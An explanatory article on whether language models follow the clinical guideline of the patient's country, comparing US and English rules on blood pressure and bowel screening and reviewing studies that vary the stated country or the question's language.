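# Does a Stated Country or the Language of the Question Change Which Clinical Guideline a Language Model Follows?

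## Why the right answer can depend on the country, and how to test whether a model notices

A clinical guideline is a published recommendation on how to test for, diagnose or treat a condition. Specialty societies and health authorities write guidelines by gathering the studies on a question, grading their quality and agreeing on advice. Many countries have their own guideline bodies, and their guidelines conflict for some patients. For example, a doctor in Leeds and a doctor in Ohio can both be right when they give different advice about the same blood pressure reading.

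Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions from people in all of these countries. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. Finding out whether they do, and what it takes to move them off that default, requires experiments, which are surprisingly easy to do badly.

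"Right" here means only that an answer matches the guideline of the patient's country. Guidelines are not law. *Hypertension in adults* (2019), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that writes guidelines for the health service in England, opens with a notice that applying its recommendations is not mandatory. Doctors often have sound reasons to depart from them, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes, but a doctor who does so normally knows what the local guideline recommends. A model that gives a patient in Leeds the American rule without saying so has not made that kind of clinical judgement.

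### Why bodies that read the same evidence disagree

Clinical guidelines can differ between countries even though medical research is shared across borders. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) use osteoporosis guidelines as an example, and attribute the differences to social and economic circumstances and preference as well as science.

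American and British guideline bodies considered the same blood pressure trial and set different treatment targets. SPRINT, a large American study, compared a systolic target (the upper number of a reading) of 120 with one of 140. According to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025), SPRINT and similar studies were largely behind the 2017 decision to lower the US target from under 140/90 to under 130/80 for most adults. NICE's committee also considered SPRINT but kept 140/90. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that the lower target brought some reduction in deaths and cardiovascular events, but also more injuries from falls and more acute kidney injury. The committee also doubted that the results would apply to British practice. The trial staff measured pressure with automated devices after a period of isolated rest, which tends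 to give lower readings than a routine British appointment, and the participants were at high risk and already on treatment.

Some of that is a scientific disagreement about whether a trial's results apply to a different population, and some is about values. Researchers could count both heart attacks and falls in SPRINT, but no trial can determine how many falls a committee should accept to prevent one heart attack.

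NICE explicitly considered cost when deciding who in Britain should get drugs for mild hypertension. In its economic model, treating people aged 60 was cost-effective at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, with some uncertainty at around 5%. Its guideline now tells doctors to discuss drugs at a risk of 10% or more. By contrast, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, grades screening and other preventive services by their net benefit. The ASCO Post's *USPSTF Issues New Recommendation Statement on Colorectal Cancer Screening* explains that health insurers must cover any service graded A or B at no charge to the patient, whatever the service costs.

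Resources matter separately from cost, because a health service can't refer people to clinics that have no staff. In England a home stool test leads to further investigation, often a colonoscopy, only if the blood in the sample exceeds a threshold. The UK National Screening Committee recommended a lower threshold in 2018, according to its *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). England is now lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, in phases that should end by March 2028, to give screening centres time to recruit. Analysts at the University of Sheffield had estimated that the change would produce 36% more positive results a year.

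The right recommendation also depends on how common a disease is. USPSTF's *Colorectal Cancer* (2021), which lowered the recommended starting age for bowel screening from 50 to 45, cites a rise of almost 15% in incidence among Americans in their forties between 2000–2002 and 2014–2016. The American Cancer Society, a charity that issues its own guidelines, used similar reasoning and also chose 45. Its *What You Need to Know About the Latest Colorectal Cancer Screening Recommendations* argues against starting earlier mainly because rates at ages 40 to 44 are less than half those at 45 to 49. A country with less bowel cancer among younger adults could apply the same logic and start later. For infections, the right treatment also depends on local antibiotic resistance. An antibiotic that cures most patients in one country is a poor first choice where resistance to it is common, even if both countries'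 committees cite the same trials.

### Two patients, four answers

A divergent case is a patient case for which two countries' guidelines make different recommendations. The rest of the argument uses two such cases, both checked against the guideline editions in force in 2026.

The first patient is an adult with a blood pressure of 134/84. The US guideline of August 2025, summarised in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, classes this as stage 1 hypertension, which covers 130 to 139 systolic or 80 to 89 diastolic (the lower number). It recommends changes to diet, exercise and other habits for every such patient. It also recommends starting drugs straight away if the patient has cardiovascular disease, a previous stroke, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, or a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5% or more on the PREVENT calculator. Everyone else tries lifestyle changes alone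 for three to six months, then starts drugs if the pressure is still 130/80 or higher. Before 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology, lower-risk patients could stay in this range without starting drugs.

Under NICE's guideline, the same person does not have hypertension. A diagnosis requires both a clinic reading of at least 140/90 and an average of at least 135/85 from a monitor worn during the day or used at home. A reading of 134/84 is below both thresholds, so the answer is the same wherever it was taken. The doctor should measure again within five years, and consider doing so sooner if the reading is close to 140/90. The guideline had no general recommendation on healthy living for people in this position until February 2026, when NICE added one for people with raised blood pressure but no diagnosis of hypertension (NICE, *Update information*).

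The second patient is 47, has no symptoms and is at average risk, which for the USPSTF means no history of bowel cancer, inflammatory bowel disease or polyps that can turn cancerous, and no known inherited disorder that sharply raises the risk. In the US this person should be screened now. The USPSTF gives screening a grade B at ages 45 to 49 and an A at 50 to 75, and it lists several acceptable methods, including a stool test every year or a colonoscopy every ten years. Its 2021 statement has not been replaced. In May, Gounder (2026) noted in *The Best Screening Colon Cancer Screening Test* that the USPSTF, the federal body whose recommendations trigger insurance coverage, had not met in over a year. That same month the American Cancer Society (2026) reaffirmed 45 as the starting age, though NEJM Clinician's *An overview of Colorectal Cancer Screening* notes that a separate recommendation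 in the new guideline acknowledges stronger evidence of net benefit from age 50.

In England, the 47-year-old is not invited for bowel screening. Ministers decided in 2018 that screening would start at 50, and the official programme overview, *Bowel cancer screening*, dates the first step of the change to April 2021. The extension is now complete, and the NHS sends a free home test every two years to everyone aged 50 to 74, according to NHS England's *NHS urges people in their 50s to return bowel screening kits* (2026). A good answer for England is therefore to expect a kit at about 50 and to see a GP (a family doctor) about any symptoms before then.

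| Patient | US guideline | Guideline or programme in England |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 134/84: diagnosis | Stage 1 hypertension | No hypertension |
| Blood pressure 134/84: next step | Lifestyle change, with drugs at once if risk is high, otherwise after 3–6 months if pressure stays at 130/80 or above | Healthy-living advice and another measurement within 5 years |
| Age 47, average risk: bowel screening | Start now | Wait for the kit at 50 |

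In both cases the old American rule resembles the current British one, so a model can appear to follow British guidance when its American knowledge is merely out of date. Until 2017 the American treatment target was 140/90, and until 2021 the USPSTF recommended bowel screening from 50. A model that knew only the old American rules would tell a 47-year-old in Leeds to wait until 50, and a grader would mark the answer correct. The test would reveal the error only if it also asked about a 47-year-old in Ohio and the model gave the same answer.

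### What can tell a model where the patient is

A prompt can carry a sign of the country in several ways, and they differ in how much they settle.

A stated location is the country or city that the prompt gives for the patient or clinician ("I live in Leeds"). It identifies the place directly, but "the UK" can be too broad. Scotland and Wales already refer people for follow-up at 80 micrograms of blood per gram of stool, while Northern Ireland and the parts of England still waiting for the change use 120. A patient with a result of 100 would get further tests in Edinburgh but might not in Leeds.

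The query language (the language a question is written in) is always present but often misleading as a clue to the country. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. English is even less helpful here because both worked cases depend on a difference between two English-speaking countries.

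When a question names the guideline ("according to NICE, ..."), the model doesn't have to infer which one applies. Clinicians may write that way, but most patients don't, and a patient who knows which guideline applies has already made the inference that the model is being tested on.

A chat product can also estimate a user's location from their internet address or their account's profile setting and pass it to the model in instructions the user never sees. Researchers who send prompts straight to the model through a programming interface bypass this step, so their results may understate how well the finished product adapts. But a researcher who types "neutral" questions into a consumer app from an office in Boston may be attaching an American location to every one of them.

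### The test one would want

The test measures whether a model switches guidelines when the country changes. Two prompts differ only in the cue to the country, either a stated country or the language of the question, and the model switches if it follows each country's own guideline.

Every test case should be one on which the two guidelines disagree, and researchers should record both recommendations beforehand, with each guideline's edition and date. One arm of the experiment gives no sign of the country. The answers in that arm show the model's default guideline, the one its answers match when nothing in the prompt points elsewhere. Each further arm adds one sign (a stated location, another query language, a named guideline or an account location) and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. Researchers should also test every combination of language and location, because if a question is in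 Spanish and gives no location, a changed answer could reflect either an inference about Spain or different training text in Spanish. They should run each prompt several times, since a model's answers can vary between runs.

Graders then score every answer against both guidelines, whichever country the prompt named. If they scored an answer to the Leeds prompt only against NICE and it failed, they couldn't tell whether the model had followed the American guideline or given an answer that would be wrong in any country.

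The arm with no sign of the country is harder to write than it seems, because ordinary wording can indicate a country. "Bowel cancer" is the usual phrase in Britain, while American guidelines use "colorectal cancer", and a mention of a GP suggests Britain rather than the United States. Drug names and laboratory units are also clues. BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for clinicians, uses different drug names and units in its US and International editions, so a case copied from either one will indicate a country unless the test writer removes these clues.

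Bergamaschi and colleagues, at Google Research and New York University, have built cases like these from that reference work. They took topics with both a US and an International edition and had a language model compare the two. They kept substantive differences in diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs, dosing limits and reasons to operate, and discarded differences of style. They turned each verified difference into a patient description with two sets of scoring criteria, one per edition, which gave 731 paired cases. An automated grader, also a language model, rates each answer against the criteria on a four-point scale, and adherence is the share of answers with the top rating. The paired criteria make it possible to test whether a model switches between editions, but the International edition doesn't represent a single country. It draws on British, European, Australasian, American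 and other guidelines, and only some topics rest mainly on UK and European sources, so an answer that matches it may not match the guideline a doctor in a particular country would follow.

The test should use only cases where the guidelines diverge, because on all the others a model that ignores the country gives the same answers as one that responds to it. A 60-year-old at average risk, for example, should have bowel screening in both Ohio and Leeds. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 cases diverge, and a model follows the American guideline perfectly whatever the prompt says. The model never adapts, but it scores 100% on the American prompts and 90% on the British ones, which a reader would take as a sign that it adapts well. On the 10 divergent cases alone, it scores 100% on the American prompts and 0% on the British ones. Many published evaluations can't be restricted this way after the fact.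 Bui and colleagues reviewed multilingual medical tests and found that none marked which questions depend on local guidelines.

### Three ways of getting the country wrong

A wrong answer to the Leeds patient can have different causes, and they call for different repairs.

The model may not know the local guideline. This can be tested by asking what that guideline, by name, recommends. If the model answers that NICE diagnoses hypertension at 130/80, its information is missing or wrong, and more detail about where the patient lives will not help. It might help to give the model the guideline's text or a search tool that can find it.

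Alternatively, the model may be able to state the local guideline but not apply it when the user gives only a location. It correctly answers "What does NICE recommend for a clinic reading of 134/84?" but still gives the American answer to "I live in Leeds and my reading was 134/84". A test that only asks about guidelines by name would miss this failure completely, and would overstate the model's performance most in the situation patients are actually in. Putting the local guideline into the prompt should help, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered from their training despite contrary text in the prompt, and other cases in which they relied too readily on flawed text.

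The error a reader is most likely to miss is an answer that uses local vocabulary but foreign thresholds. Suppose the model advises the Leeds patient to see a GP, recommends QRISK (the risk calculator that NICE specifies), uses British spelling, and says that 134/84 is stage 1 hypertension, which is the American classification. The mistake is easy to make because both guidelines use the term "stage 1 hypertension". In the American guideline it starts at 130/80, and in NICE's it starts at 140/90, which the American guideline classes as stage 2. A grader looking for signs of localisation would find plenty, and the patient would have every reason to believe the advice is British. Scoring criteria therefore need to test the number and the recommended action, and give no credit for mentioning the NHS.

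The threshold in such an answer may be wrong because the model learned British medical vocabulary but not the British rule, or because it learned the rule but did not apply it. The answer alone does not show which, but the named-guideline arm distinguishes the two cases here as well.

### What two adherence rates reveal

Studies often report only one adherence rate per country, which doesn't show how often a model gets the same case right for both countries. Suppose a model answers 100 cases where the guidelines of countries A and B differ, once with a sign of country A in the prompt and once with a sign of country B. If 70 of the answers for A match A's guideline and 60 of the answers for B match B's, the model could have gotten both answers right in anywhere from 30 to 60 cases.

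Suppose a model is tested on 100 cases and gets 70 right for country A and 60 right for country B. At most 60 cases can be right for both countries. At least 30 must be, because the model got only 30 cases wrong for A, so at least 30 of its 60 correct answers for B are on cases it also got right for A. In general, with rates *a* and *b*, the share right for both lies between *a* + *b* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two rates.

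That is a wide interval, and the two percentages alone can't narrow it. Multiplying 70% by 60% to get 42% assumes that success for one country is unrelated to success for the other, and there is little reason to believe that. Some diseases are easy for a model in every country. On others, a model that strongly favours one guideline tends to succeed for country A and fail for country B. Case-by-case results would settle the matter.

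If no answer can satisfy both guidelines, a model that ignores the stated country can't have two rates that add up to more than 100%, because every case it gets right for A it gets wrong for B. Rates of 90% and 10%, or of 50% and 50%, therefore don't prove any switching. Rates of 90% and 40% mean that the model switched in at least 30% of cases, as do rates of 70% and 60%, although with the first pair it can't have switched in more than 40%. Adding the rates also guards against mistaking luck for switching. A model that chose between the guidelines by tossing a coin for each prompt would be right for both countries in about 25 cases out of 100 without responding to the country, but its two rates would still add up to about 100%, apart from sampling noise.

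This approach works only if no answer can satisfy both guidelines, but often one can. For the patient with 134/84 and a low cardiovascular risk, "Cut down on salt, take more exercise and have it checked again in three months" fairly describes the first step in the American guideline. Since February 2026 it also fits NICE's guideline, which now includes the healthy-living advice and has always allowed earlier checks near the threshold. The guidelines still differ on the diagnosis and on what should happen if the pressure stays where it is, but an answer that mentions neither can pass under both. A test writer can separate them by giving the patient a PREVENT risk of 9% and no other illness, because the American guideline then recommends drugs at once and the British one does not. An answer that lists both rules ("from 45 in the United States, from 50 in England") also passes under both. That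 helps someone whose country is unknown, but it isn't evidence that the model switches guidelines by country.

Overlap of this kind can account for an entire result even when the model never switches. Suppose the model gives the same answer to both prompts in all 100 cases. The answer is acceptable under both guidelines in 30 cases, only under A's in 40, and only under B's in 30. The adherence rates are then 70% for A and 60% for B, the same figures the calculation started with, and 30% of cases are right for both.

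To correct for this, researchers can remove the answers that pass under both guidelines before calculating the bounds. If each arm has 5 such answers, the rates fall to 65% and 55%, and true switching lies between 20% and 55% of cases. If each arm has 30, the rates fall to 40% and 30%, and the minimum drops to zero. Researchers can do this only if they have scored each answer against both guidelines.

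## Experiments that name the country in the prompt

Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 paired cases from BMJ Best Practice that come close to an ideal test of whether a model switches guidelines when the country changes. The two prompts in each pair describe the same patient in different countries, and the recommendations for those countries differ and are both on record. Their November 2026 preprint covers only Google's Gemini models, seven in all. Two smaller studies, one on antibiotics and one on kidney disease, named a country in medical prompts for models from other companies.

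### How Google built and graded the cases

The cases come from 82 topics. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked for differences between the US and International editions. For each one it found, it had to copy the exact wording from both editions and list the countries where the International recommendation applies. The same model, prompted as an independent auditor, then tried to reject each difference. It could reject one, for example, if both editions offered both options equally, which should remove many cases where a single answer would pass under both guidelines.

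For each difference that survived, Gemini wrote a case about a patient whose treatment depends on it, for instance by setting a risk score between the two editions' thresholds. In the paper's example, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone with type 2 diabetes between the ages of 40 and 75. On this point the International edition follows NICE and routinely offers a statin only when the risk is at least 10%. The right plan therefore includes a statin if she lives in the United States but not if she lives in Britain.

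Her 4.5% comes from QRISK3, the British calculator. Automated checks removed guideline names such as NICE from the cases, but a QRISK3 score is harder to remove because NICE sets its threshold on that calculator's scale. The score is therefore a clue pointing to Britain, even in the version of the case set in America.

The researchers used a short prompt that gave the model the role of an expert clinician, supplied the case, and asked for a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan. They included the practice location and country among the other details in the case record and did not ask for local guidance. Clinical software would supply a location in roughly the same way. A patient who writes "I live in Leeds" makes the country more prominent, so the results may not apply to patients' questions.

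Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded the answers. Its criteria for each case included the action that the local edition recommends and the other edition's alternative, which the plan had to avoid. The researchers checked the grader against physicians' ratings of 200 AI-written plans for a further set of American cases, and it agreed exactly on 178.

The 89% agreement is weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy than it seems, because the researchers had tuned the grader's prompt on the same 200 ratings and the physicians had seen a rating from an earlier version of the grader before giving their own. The physicians also put 158 of the 200 plans in the top category, so a grader that gave every plan the top rating would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Of the 42 plans the physicians marked down, the grader gave 13 the top rating. The researchers did no comparable check on the regional pairs, where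 the grader must distinguish between two defensible recommendations, and they call for one.

### American cases come out ahead

Each model answered every case five times under four conditions. In the first, it had only the case and its location. In the others, it also had web search results, the matching edition of BMJ Best Practice, or the other region's edition. The table shows averages over the seven models for the first three conditions. The paper reports the averages for the matching edition and the changes between conditions, and the other averages were calculated from these by subtraction. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible share of pairs answered correctly on both sides, given the two rates.

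| What the model had | US cases | International cases | Gap (points) | Pairs right on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 | 27.3% to 58.1% |
| Location and web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 | 31.1% to 62.3% |
| Location and matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 | 59.4% to 77.0% |

When the location was the only cue, all seven models did better on the American versions. But the gap is far smaller than it would be if they always applied the American rule. A model that did so should score close to zero on the International versions, because their criteria exclude the American alternative.

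The models also did not follow the American edition especially closely. They met its standard in about seven of ten American cases, compared with an average of 77% on the study's main benchmark of 3,200 cases, all from US editions. The grading differed slightly, so the comparison is rough. The standard is also demanding. Nine primary care physicians working without AI reached 50.5% on the 200 American cases used to check the grader. However, more than half of those cases involved hospital or specialist care, and doctors tend to write shorter plans, which this kind of grading penalises.

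Web search raised adherence by 4.2 points on International cases and lowered it by 0.4 on American ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned American guidance well enough for search to add little. Each model wrote one batch of queries, received the top two results for each, and could not search again if those results were old or American. A system that searches repeatedly and filters by country might do better, but the study didn't test one.

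Putting the matching edition into the prompt helped much more, adding 18.9 points on International cases and about 13 on American ones. The gap fell to 5.4 points and largely closed on most of the five standard Flash models. The other two models belong to the smaller Flash Lite line. Almost a quarter of the International answers still failed with the right edition in the prompt.

The length of that text may be part of the problem. A full edition covers many kinds of patient, and the model has to find the part that applies to the patient in question. On the main benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.4% with the full article and 96.2% with only the relevant extract. The regional test used full editions, so 77.0% probably understates how well a model could do with the right local text in a better format.

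In the fourth condition, the most worrying for anyone who builds such a product, the researchers attached the wrong region's edition, for example the American text for a patient in Britain. Adherence fell below the location-only level on both American and International cases. The models often followed the document rather than the country in the case record. The prompt described the attached text as "the relevant clinical guideline", so a model that followed it was doing as instructed, but a retrieval system that fetched the wrong country's page would present it in much the same way. Bergamaschi and colleagues also find the drop encouraging in one respect, because if models follow whatever text they receive, a hospital can steer them to local practice by supplying the local text.

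### How much of this is switching

With the matching edition, the two rates add up to 159.4%, so the average model got both versions right in at least 59.4% of pairs and at most 77.0%. The prompts in each pair differ in both the stated location and the attached edition, and the wrong-edition result suggests that the edition accounts for much of the change in answers. The 59.4% is therefore better evidence that models can apply two conflicting guidelines when given the right one each time than of how often they switch when only the country changes.

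In the first row of the table, which covers the effect of a stated location, the sum is 127.3%, so between 27.3% and 58.1% of pairs are right on both sides. Models therefore seem to switch in a fair number of cases and to fail in at least four out of ten. Outsiders can't narrow this range because the paper doesn't report results pair by pair, and the authors can't currently release the cases, which derive from licensed text.

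Even the lower figure may be too high. The grader's top rating covers an "alternative but clinically appropriate choice" as well as the recommended action, so some cautious plans could pass in both countries. The study reports scores only under the criteria for the region in the prompt, so it can't correct for such plans.

Outdated American knowledge could inflate the International score too. The same study includes 630 cases on which BMJ Best Practice recently changed its American advice. The models averaged 70.9% on these cases and often applied the old rule. One of the patients is a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension by the American definition and a cardiovascular risk of 8.4% on PREVENT. His risk is below the old American threshold for drug treatment, 10%, but above the current one, 7.5%. A model that still applies the old rule would therefore be wrong if he lived in the United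 States but right if he lived in the UK. It is unknown how many of the 731 pairs follow this pattern.

The study also describes no arm without a region, so it doesn't measure which guideline the models follow by default on these cases. The 58.1% may be a large improvement on the figure with no location stated. It could equally be the same figure, with the American location producing the gap by pulling answers towards the US edition. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that adding an American location altered the advice of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of these seven models, which is some evidence that a stated location changes answers.

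Gemini's role at every stage is harder to correct for. It wrote the cases and the criteria, answered the cases, and graded the answers, so a misunderstanding shared across these stages could go undetected. If Gemini misread an International recommendation when writing the criteria, the grader would mark down correct local answers and the gap would look too wide. If the grader is biased toward American guidelines, it would score American plans too generously on International cases and the gap would look too narrow. The study tested only the Flash and Flash Lite models. It used Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon to pick illustrative cases but didn't test that model.

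The label "international" can be misleading, because that edition draws partly on American guidelines, and both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy health systems. Listing the countries where each recommendation applies helps prevent a British rule from being treated as a worldwide one, but it doesn't make the result informative about a patient in Nairobi, where the recommended test or drug may be unavailable.

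### British words with American thresholds

Bergamaschi and colleagues mention that International answers can go wrong through a mismatch between vocabulary and content. Models might refer to NHS pathways, send the patient to hospital by calling 999, or order Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid nearly identical to the lactated Ringer's used in American hospitals) while applying diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States. The researchers do not report how many answers had this mismatch, so it could be a handful or hundreds.

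*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) offers independent evidence that a country name easily changes a model's vocabulary. Col and Chan sent five models 100 everyday requests unrelated to place, such as one for a metaphor about time, and repeated each request for 193 countries. Without a country in the prompt, the models mentioned the relevant place in at most 0.04% of answers. When the background instructions gave the user's country, the rate rose to 12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.2% for GPT-5-nano and 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

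None of this was medical, and the background instructions also asked the model to "avoid being generic", which encourages local references. The rates might be lower with plainer wording. Still, one model worked Kiribati into a metaphor about time. If models add local references that readily, a mention of the NHS in a treatment plan is weak evidence about where the plan's thresholds come from.

The prompt for the missing arm without a region should leave out the location field altogether. When Col and Chan filled the field with "Unknown", Llama 3.1 8B still referred to places in 2.2% of its answers, and some models treated Unknown as a real place with its own locals.

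### Antibiotics in four countries

Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *GP or ChatGPT?*, tested six models from several companies on antibiotic prescribing, where local guidelines are particularly useful because resistance varies by country. The researchers gave the models 24 short cases of common problems such as sore throats, urinary infections and acne. Half of the cases called for an antibiotic. The models gave a diagnosis, a decision on whether to prescribe, a drug, a dose and duration, advice for the patient, and the guideline they had used. The researchers compared the answers with national guidelines from the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway.

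All the prompts were in English. Those for the UK, Ireland and Norway named the country, but the American baseline apparently used the cases without any country. The baseline therefore shows how well the models' default answers match American guidelines, a kind of measurement missing from Google's study. It can't show how the models respond when the prompt names the United States.

| | No country stated, US guideline | UK | Ireland | Norway |
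|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right antibiotic, average of six models | 85% | 71% | 83% | 56% |
| Right dose and duration, average of six models | 40% | 31% | 18% | 6% |
| Right dose and duration, ChatGPT | 75% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Right dose and duration, Claude | 50% | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| Correct national guideline cited, average of six models | 73% | 60% | 20% | 8% |

(The six-model averages follow from the paper's figures for each model.)

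The choice of drug remained fairly accurate outside Norway. Nguyen and colleagues explain that similar types of antibiotic suit the same infection in different countries. This similarity also makes drug choice a poor test of whether a model switches guidelines, because a model could still name the right drug for most Irish patients even if the word "Ireland" had no effect on its answer.

Agreement on dose and duration varied much more by country. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, matched the American guideline in 75% of cases, the British in 25%, the Irish in 17% and the Norwegian in none. These percentages are all multiples of a twelfth, so they appear to be based on the 12 cases that needed an antibiotic, with matches in nine, three, two and zero cases. With so few cases, a single one changes a rate by about 8 percentage points.

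Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models learned largely from American material, since accuracy was highest for the United States. The dosing results for ChatGPT, Copilot and Mistral Large 2 fit that explanation, but those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't. Claude gave the right dose and duration in 11 of 12 cases for the UK, but in only 6 for the United States and 1 for Norway. Gemini was right in one case each for the United States, the UK and Ireland and in none for Norway, so it did poorly on dosing whichever country was named.

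The bounds on switching are of little use here. ChatGPT's American and British rates add up to 100%, which is possible without any switching. Claude's add up to 142%, so it was right for both countries in at least 5 of the 12 cases. But the same dose may have been right under both guidelines in those cases, and the paper doesn't identify where the guidelines agree. It also doesn't report whether a wrong dose for Norway matched the American guideline or was wrong under every guideline.

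Citations are a cleaner test, because each country has its own guideline to cite. No model cited the correct Norwegian guideline in more than 13% of its answers, and Llama 3.1 never did. This may be partly because the Norwegian guideline was the only one of the four not in English. But language can't be the whole explanation, because Ireland's guideline is online and in English, and four of the six models cited it correctly in 8% of answers or fewer. A small country's guideline probably makes up little of the training text, whatever its language.

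As with the NHS vocabulary, a correct citation didn't guarantee correct treatment. ChatGPT cited the right British guideline in 96% of its answers but gave the right British dose and duration in only a quarter of the cases that needed them. A GP who saw the reference would reasonably assume that the dose and duration came from it.

One GP in each country answered the same cases. All four cited their national guideline correctly every time, chose the recommended antibiotic in 58% to 92% of cases, and gave the right dose and duration in 50% to 75%. With one doctor per country, these figures can't separate national habits from personal ones. The doctors knew which guideline applied but sometimes departed from its details, whereas the models usually cited the wrong guideline for Ireland and Norway.

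The paper has several errors. It appeared in March 2025 but dates its queries to August 2025, presumably meaning August 2024. The GPs' overall mean is 79% in the text but 74% in the abstract, which matches the average of the four values in the paper's table. Claude's rate of correct Irish citations is 54% in one place and 59% in another. These errors don't change the broad pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

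The bigger limitation is that newer models have superseded all six, and current ones may well dose better. More recent evidence on citations is not encouraging. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that no model, including GPT-5, named the source guideline correctly more than 60% of the time for any country or international body.

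### When the country should make no difference

A changed answer can also be a bad sign, as *Does Country Matter?* (Munira and Kabir, 2026) shows. The study used the records of 284 adults from a community survey in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had chronic kidney disease according to laboratory tests. Munira and Kabir gave two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, nine facts about each person, such as diabetes, anaemia and age group, and asked them to answer 1 for kidney disease or 0 for none. Both models classified 156 people correctly when the prompt gave the country as Bangladesh. Munira and Kabir then repeated the test for those 156 people with each of 25 other countries, changing nothing else in the prompt.

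Laboratory results determine who has the disease here, and no local guideline is involved. Replacing "Bangladesh" with "Norway" in a patient's record should therefore not change the answer, except in borderline cases, where a doctor might take the country's disease rate into account.

Mistral's diagnoses mostly stayed the same when the country changed. It missed two of the 65 people with kidney disease when the country was Iceland and none for any other country, but it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 people without the disease when the country was the United Arab Emirates. Qwen's diagnoses varied more. It found all 65 people with the disease when the country was the United States, Canada, India or China, but only 50 (76.9%) when it was Norway or Iceland. All of Qwen's errors were missed cases, so some country names made it less likely to diagnose kidney disease.

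Disease rates don't explain the pattern. Kidney disease is relatively common in Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, yet Qwen found fewer cases under those labels than under the Bangladeshi one. The disease is much less common in Finland and Norway, and Qwen missed 6 cases under the Finnish label but 15 under the Norwegian one. Munira and Kabir suggest that country names carry associations from the training text that have little to do with medicine, though they can't identify the mechanism from their experiment.

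The design somewhat exaggerates the harm. The experiment included only people whom both models had classified correctly at first, so any change had to be for the worse, and it couldn't detect a country name correcting an earlier mistake. It also didn't test another kind of irrelevant edit, such as a changed patient number, to measure how much these models' answers change under any alteration. Models of this size, answering in one digit with no room to reason, may behave quite differently from the ones behind current chatbots.

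The result still matters for the guideline experiments because counting only how often answers change with the country would have made Qwen look more sensitive to place than Mistral, although Qwen had only missed more disease.

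## Experiments that ask the same question in another language

Many people never tell a chatbot where they are, so the language of the question may be the model's only clue to their country. Two studies gave models the same cases in more than one language and compared the answers with national guidelines or local practice. In one, on brain imaging, the models' recommendations mostly matched American guidelines in both French and English. In the other, on bowel cancer screening, the scores barely changed with the language. Neither study can rule out an effect of language, because the first was too small and the second didn't control the other clues to the country.

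### Thirty imaging cases from Lille

*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) used 30 invented cases in which an American professional society recommends one thing and a society elsewhere recommends another. Two neuroradiologists at Lille University Hospital chose situations like those they saw at work. The recommendations could differ on whether to scan the patient, which type of scan to use, how soon to do it, or which technical settings to use. The cases draw on 30 guidelines from 18 societies in the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Europe as a whole.

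*Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage* (Bazerbachi, 2026), the medical thesis behind the article, gives examples of such conflicts. When doctors suspect a stroke caused by a blocked artery, the French health authority recommends MRI, which is more sensitive, while the American College of Radiology recommends CT without contrast, which is easier to get quickly. This fits how each country treats stroke, since French doctors usually confirm the stroke on MRI before starting treatment, while American doctors use CT mainly to rule out other causes. Some conflicts are also legal. French law requires a confirmatory test before doctors declare brain death, even if the bedside examination is conclusive. In the United States, doctors need one only if the examination is inconclusive.

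The Lille team tested three general models in March and April 2025: o3 from OpenAI, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the first arm, the prompt contained only the case. The team wrote the cases in English, translated them into French, and repeated the queries a day later. Two neuroradiologists judged the answers against both guidelines and agreed on 93% of their ratings. If a model recommended a wrong or non-existent test, they counted the answer as following neither guideline.

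This is close to the test one would want. The table shows the results for all the arms, each out of 30 cases.

| Prompt | Guideline the answer should match | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case only, in English | none named (matches with US guideline) | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Case only, in French | none named (matches with US guideline) | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Guideline named | US | 23 | 24 | 26 |
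| Guideline named | non-US | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Guideline named, with web search | US | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Guideline named, with web search | non-US | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Guideline named and attached as a PDF | US | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Guideline named and attached as a PDF | non-US | 27 | 24 | 26 |

With no guideline named, all three models matched the American guideline in 27 of 30 cases in English and in 24 to 26 in French. The second run gave similar results. Mistral's French origin made no visible difference.

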